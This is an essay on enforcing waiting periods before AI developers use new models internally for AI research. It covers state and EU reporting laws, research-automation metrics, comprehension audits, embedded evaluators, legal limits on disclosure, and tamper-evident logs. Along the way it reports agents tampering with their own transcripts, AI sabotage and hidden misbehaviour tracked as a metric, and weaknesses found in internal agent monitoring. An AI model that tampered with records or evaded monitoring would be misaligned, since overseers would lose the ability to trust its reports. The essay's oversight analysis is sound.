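American states differ on whether to require outside checks on AI developers. CSIS reports that California and New York ask developers only to say whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits starting in 2028.

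### Would these reports reveal a violation?

None of these laws contains a waiting period. If Congress added one without new reporting duties, the existing reports would probably not reveal the company that used its new model on day 30.

In California, the company could wait to publish its report on the model until it gave outsiders access. Its next summary for the Office of Emergency Services might mention the model, but would not have to say when training ended or what work the model had done. The summaries are also three months apart, so one could arrive after a 60-day wait had ended. Nor would the company have to report an incident, because using an obedient model too early does not meet California's definition. That definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, though it also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

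European officials might at least know that the model existed. A company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has crossed or will cross 10^25 operations, so the notice can be due before training ends. But it isn't clear that the EU AI Act applies to a model the company keeps to itself.

Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment. One argument for coverage is that the Act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service", which can include supplying a system for their own use. The main arguments against coverage rely on the exemptions for scientific research and for development before release. The preamble also says that the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or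 service. A developer could argue that a model writing training code is such a process, and a regulator could reply that the next product depends on that code.

The gap can last for months. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. A developer could finish or break a 60-day waiting period long before the public knew the model existed.

The state laws offer an indirect way to enforce a waiting period. California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into its framework, failing to wait could violate state law. But a developer has little reason to volunteer for this, and a $1 million fine is far less than the $300 million that a month's lead was worth in the earlier example. The maximum European fine, 3% of revenue, would exceed that gain for any company with more than $10 billion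 in revenue.

In their paper on a possible intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues conclude that current laws either cover internal AI research poorly or don't specify what companies should measure. They suggest standard reports to governments and auditors on how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labor, how much of the research AI produces, and how they decide to use a new model more widely inside the company.

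### Measuring how much of the research AI does

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed proposal also led by Chan, describes 14 metrics drawn from experiments, staff surveys and company records. It recommends that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. The table matches six of the metrics to restrictions they could help enforce.

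| Metric | What it shows | Restriction it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of compute | How much computing power goes to each kind of research | Compute share |
| AI permission lists | What AI systems may do without human approval | Ban on self-improvement without human input |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI helps to choose research plans or approve training runs | Ban on self-improvement without human input |
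| Researchers' time | How many hours people spend checking AI's work | A minimum level of human oversight |
| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of all research spending | A limit that starts at a set level of automation |
| Subversion incidents | How often AI systems sabotage work or hide misbehavior | Conditions for continuing to use a model |

The capital share is the easiest to calculate. If a company spends $3 billion on compute and $1 billion on its researchers, the share is 75%. If its compute spending later rises to $9 billion and its spending on researchers stays the same, the share rises to 90%. That increase could mean that AI has taken over much of the work, or only that the company bought chips for a bigger training run, so a regulator would have to consider it alongside the other metrics.

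None of the 14 metrics would show that a company had broken a waiting period, because they measure how much research AI does, and a waiting period depends on which model does the research. A regulator would also need the date when each model finished training and a count of the research jobs each model had done since then. Both are simpler than most of what the metrics require.

Bodkin and colleagues object that nobody has said what value of any metric would be too high. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on automated research, but neither has named a level at which it would slow down. A metric can support a ban only after legislators or regulators set a limit for it.

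### Checking that people understand the work

Comprehension audits avoid this problem because a team either understands its work or fails the audit. In support of the idea, Bodkin and colleagues analyzed leading open-source AI projects and found that the projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line.

Under their plan, auditors study a piece of work before they tell the team that they have chosen it. They then hold a meeting soon enough that nobody has time to cram. During the meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes, team members may use AI to find files but not to answer questions. If the team fails, the company can't release any system that depends on the work or use it internally. If the meeting doesn't take place, the same restrictions apply until it does. The company can appeal to a review board, and a failure shouldn't affect anyone's performance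 review.

If auditors choose work at random, the number of audits they need in order to find at least one failure is:

audits needed = ln(1 − desired chance of detection) ÷ ln(1 − failure rate)

If teams don't understand a quarter of the company's work, then by the formula auditors need 17 audits for a 99% chance of finding a failure. If that share is only 5%, they need 90.

Random audits can detect a problem that is common across a company's projects, but they are likely to miss a rare violation. If one project in 1,000 broke a waiting period, 17 random audits would have less than a 2% chance of including it. To catch a deliberate violation, auditors would have to select suspicious projects, and they would need the logs and compute records to identify them.

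### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could look through those records themselves. Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, published in October 2026. The evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

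Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

OpenAI began a pilot in November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as an employee.

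Other developers have made a weaker commitment. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, President Trump and six AI companies agreed on a voluntary accord in late September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

- technical controls, including monitoring of a model's abilities and behavior during training and use;
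- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, and each company can interpret its promises differently. None of the four layers limits the use of AI for AI research. They would still help a regulator enforce such a limit, because the outside evaluator and the board committee would already be in place.

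Evaluators with good access could detect a waiting-period violation fairly easily. They could ask the engineers when training ended, then search the records for research jobs the new model had done since then. Existing evaluators study other questions, mainly whether models are dangerous and whether safeguards work. A law would have to add this task and require the company to give access to whoever performed it.

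### Reports that are wrong, incomplete or unread

Companies can make mistakes in their reports without intending to deceive anyone. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research. Anthropic surveyed its staff about how they used its model, and counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". METR thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to reveal much about the risk, and that the report's evidence didn't justify its conclusion. METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because its own tests and other evidence also suggested the risk was very low.

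A company also can't report a problem that it hasn't noticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's account, says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap it had previously missed in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse.

Selective reporting is harder to catch than false reporting because each statement may be true. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that companies could publish strong test results and leave out weak ones. A law can reduce this by prescribing the same measurements for every company and requiring a figure for each, even when it is zero. A company would then have to lie to hide a bad result.

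Regulators may also receive more than they can read. American banks and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2018 survey of banks by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group that wants lighter rules, law enforcement had followed up on a median of about 4% of the banks' reports. Banks have good reason to report anything doubtful because they can face penalties for missing a suspicious transaction but rarely for reporting a harmless one.

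There are few AI developers, but each produces a lot of material. Anthropic's August report ran to 186 pages and covered events only up to July 15, a delay that Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers long at the current pace of AI. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer, and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. His objection is strong against relying on six people to find every danger, but weaker against having them check a waiting period, because they could use a few dates and job counts to decide where to look.

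### Evaluators who depend on the company

Evaluators need the company's cooperation even when it doesn't pay them. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but METR still had to take many of the company's answers on trust. It also doubted that its methods would work against a developer trying to game the review.

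The companies also choose who evaluates them. Reuters reported in October, according to CNA, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. An evaluator may worry about losing its access if it publishes something embarrassing, and the company could replace it with a less demanding one.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy for this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists had auditors assigned to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80%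 less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

An AI regulator could copy most of this by choosing evaluators from an approved list, paying them from a fee on all developers and sending a second team to repeat some of the work. Random assignment would be harder, because few organizations have the necessary skills and evaluators need months to learn how a company operates. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which shows that evaluators need not depend on developers for all their money. But METR has no legal right to enter a company that refuses to admit it.

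### When AI agents keep the records

Much of the evidence of automated research comes from the agents that do it. A company might ask an agent to describe each job it completes and say whether the job concerned safety or capabilities. The agent could misunderstand the question or hide something. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts, according to Chan and colleagues' paper on an intelligence explosion.

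Monitoring systems have weaknesses too. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. Later that year, people from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found more at OpenAI. METR argued in October that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behavior as carefully as critical security systems.

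Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that AI agents could also make research easier to audit. Agents leave long logs and written reasoning, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees wouldn't accept. The safest approach is for the software that runs the models to record the most important facts, such as which model did a job, when it ran and how many chips it used, and store them where no agent can change them. An agent could still lie about the purpose of an experiment, but the records would expose a false claim that an older model had carried it out.

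### Protecting trade secrets

Developers fear that reports will teach their competitors how to build better models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says that Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. The METR team at Anthropic works separately from METR's other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

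Redaction protects secrets but can leave readers with conclusions they can't check. Sometimes readers lose little. METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted from its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, except where noted. In METR's October assessment of Anthropic, however, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

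Confidential reports to a regulator avoid much of this conflict. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law, and federal employees commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without authorization. The Supreme Court also held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the government may owe a company compensation under the Constitution if it promises to keep a trade secret confidential and then reveals it.

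Confidentiality makes it harder for the public to judge the regulator. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House planned to share its voluntary process for vetting new models only with selected companies. Outsiders couldn't tell whether such a process was demanding or favored one company. A regulator could at least publish its rules, the number of violations it found and the penalties it imposed, while keeping the technical evidence secret.

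A regulator can check whether a company has altered its records without holding a copy of them. The company can run its daily log through a program that produces a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, and send the regulator only the hash, which doesn't reveal the log. If an inspector later asks to see the log, the inspector can recalculate the hash and compare it with the one the company sent. Changing a single character would produce a different hash, so the company can't alter the log undetected after it comes under suspicion.

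A hash doesn't show that the log was complete in the first place. An inspector could test this by comparing the logged work with a tamper-resistant meter on the chips. In the earlier example, a developer secretly ran its new model on 500 of its 100,000 chips, so the log would be missing 12,000 of the data center's 2.4 million chip-hours each day, or 0.5%. The meter's error would have to be smaller than that, and the developer would have to account for idle time. The developer could also label the forbidden job as customer service, so inspectors would still have to open a sample of the records.

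### Limits on compelled disclosure

American courts treat many disclosure duties as compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. They are most lenient when the duty covers plain commercial facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let a state require factual, uncontroversial information in lawyers' advertisements if the duty was reasonably related to preventing deception and not too burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court declined to apply this test to a California law that made clinics post notices about state-funded services, including abortion.

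Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California are more threatening to AI laws. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a requirement that social media companies tell the state how they defined and policed content such as hate speech. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a requirement that online businesses assess the risks their products posed to children. The court found that both requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies give opinions on contested subjects. The assessments about children were to go to the attorney general rather than the public, so a reporting law may violate the First Amendment even if the filings are confidential.

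An AI developer could make the same argument against a duty to assess catastrophic risk. California could reply that preventing mass casualties is a stronger reason for disclosure than policing online speech, and that the internal-use summaries it requires cover assessments the company has already made. It is hard to predict which side would win.

A law can require an AI company to report its own violations, because the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination doesn't cover corporations. Individual employees do have that protection, so a law that imposed the duty on an engineer personally would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge.

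A reporting duty has the best chance of surviving if it covers facts, such as when training ended, how many chips were in use and which model did each job. Whether an experiment was dangerous is an opinion, and even calling work "capabilities research" involves some judgment. A statute could therefore require the company to describe the work it did and let the regulator's own evaluators decide whether that work was legal.
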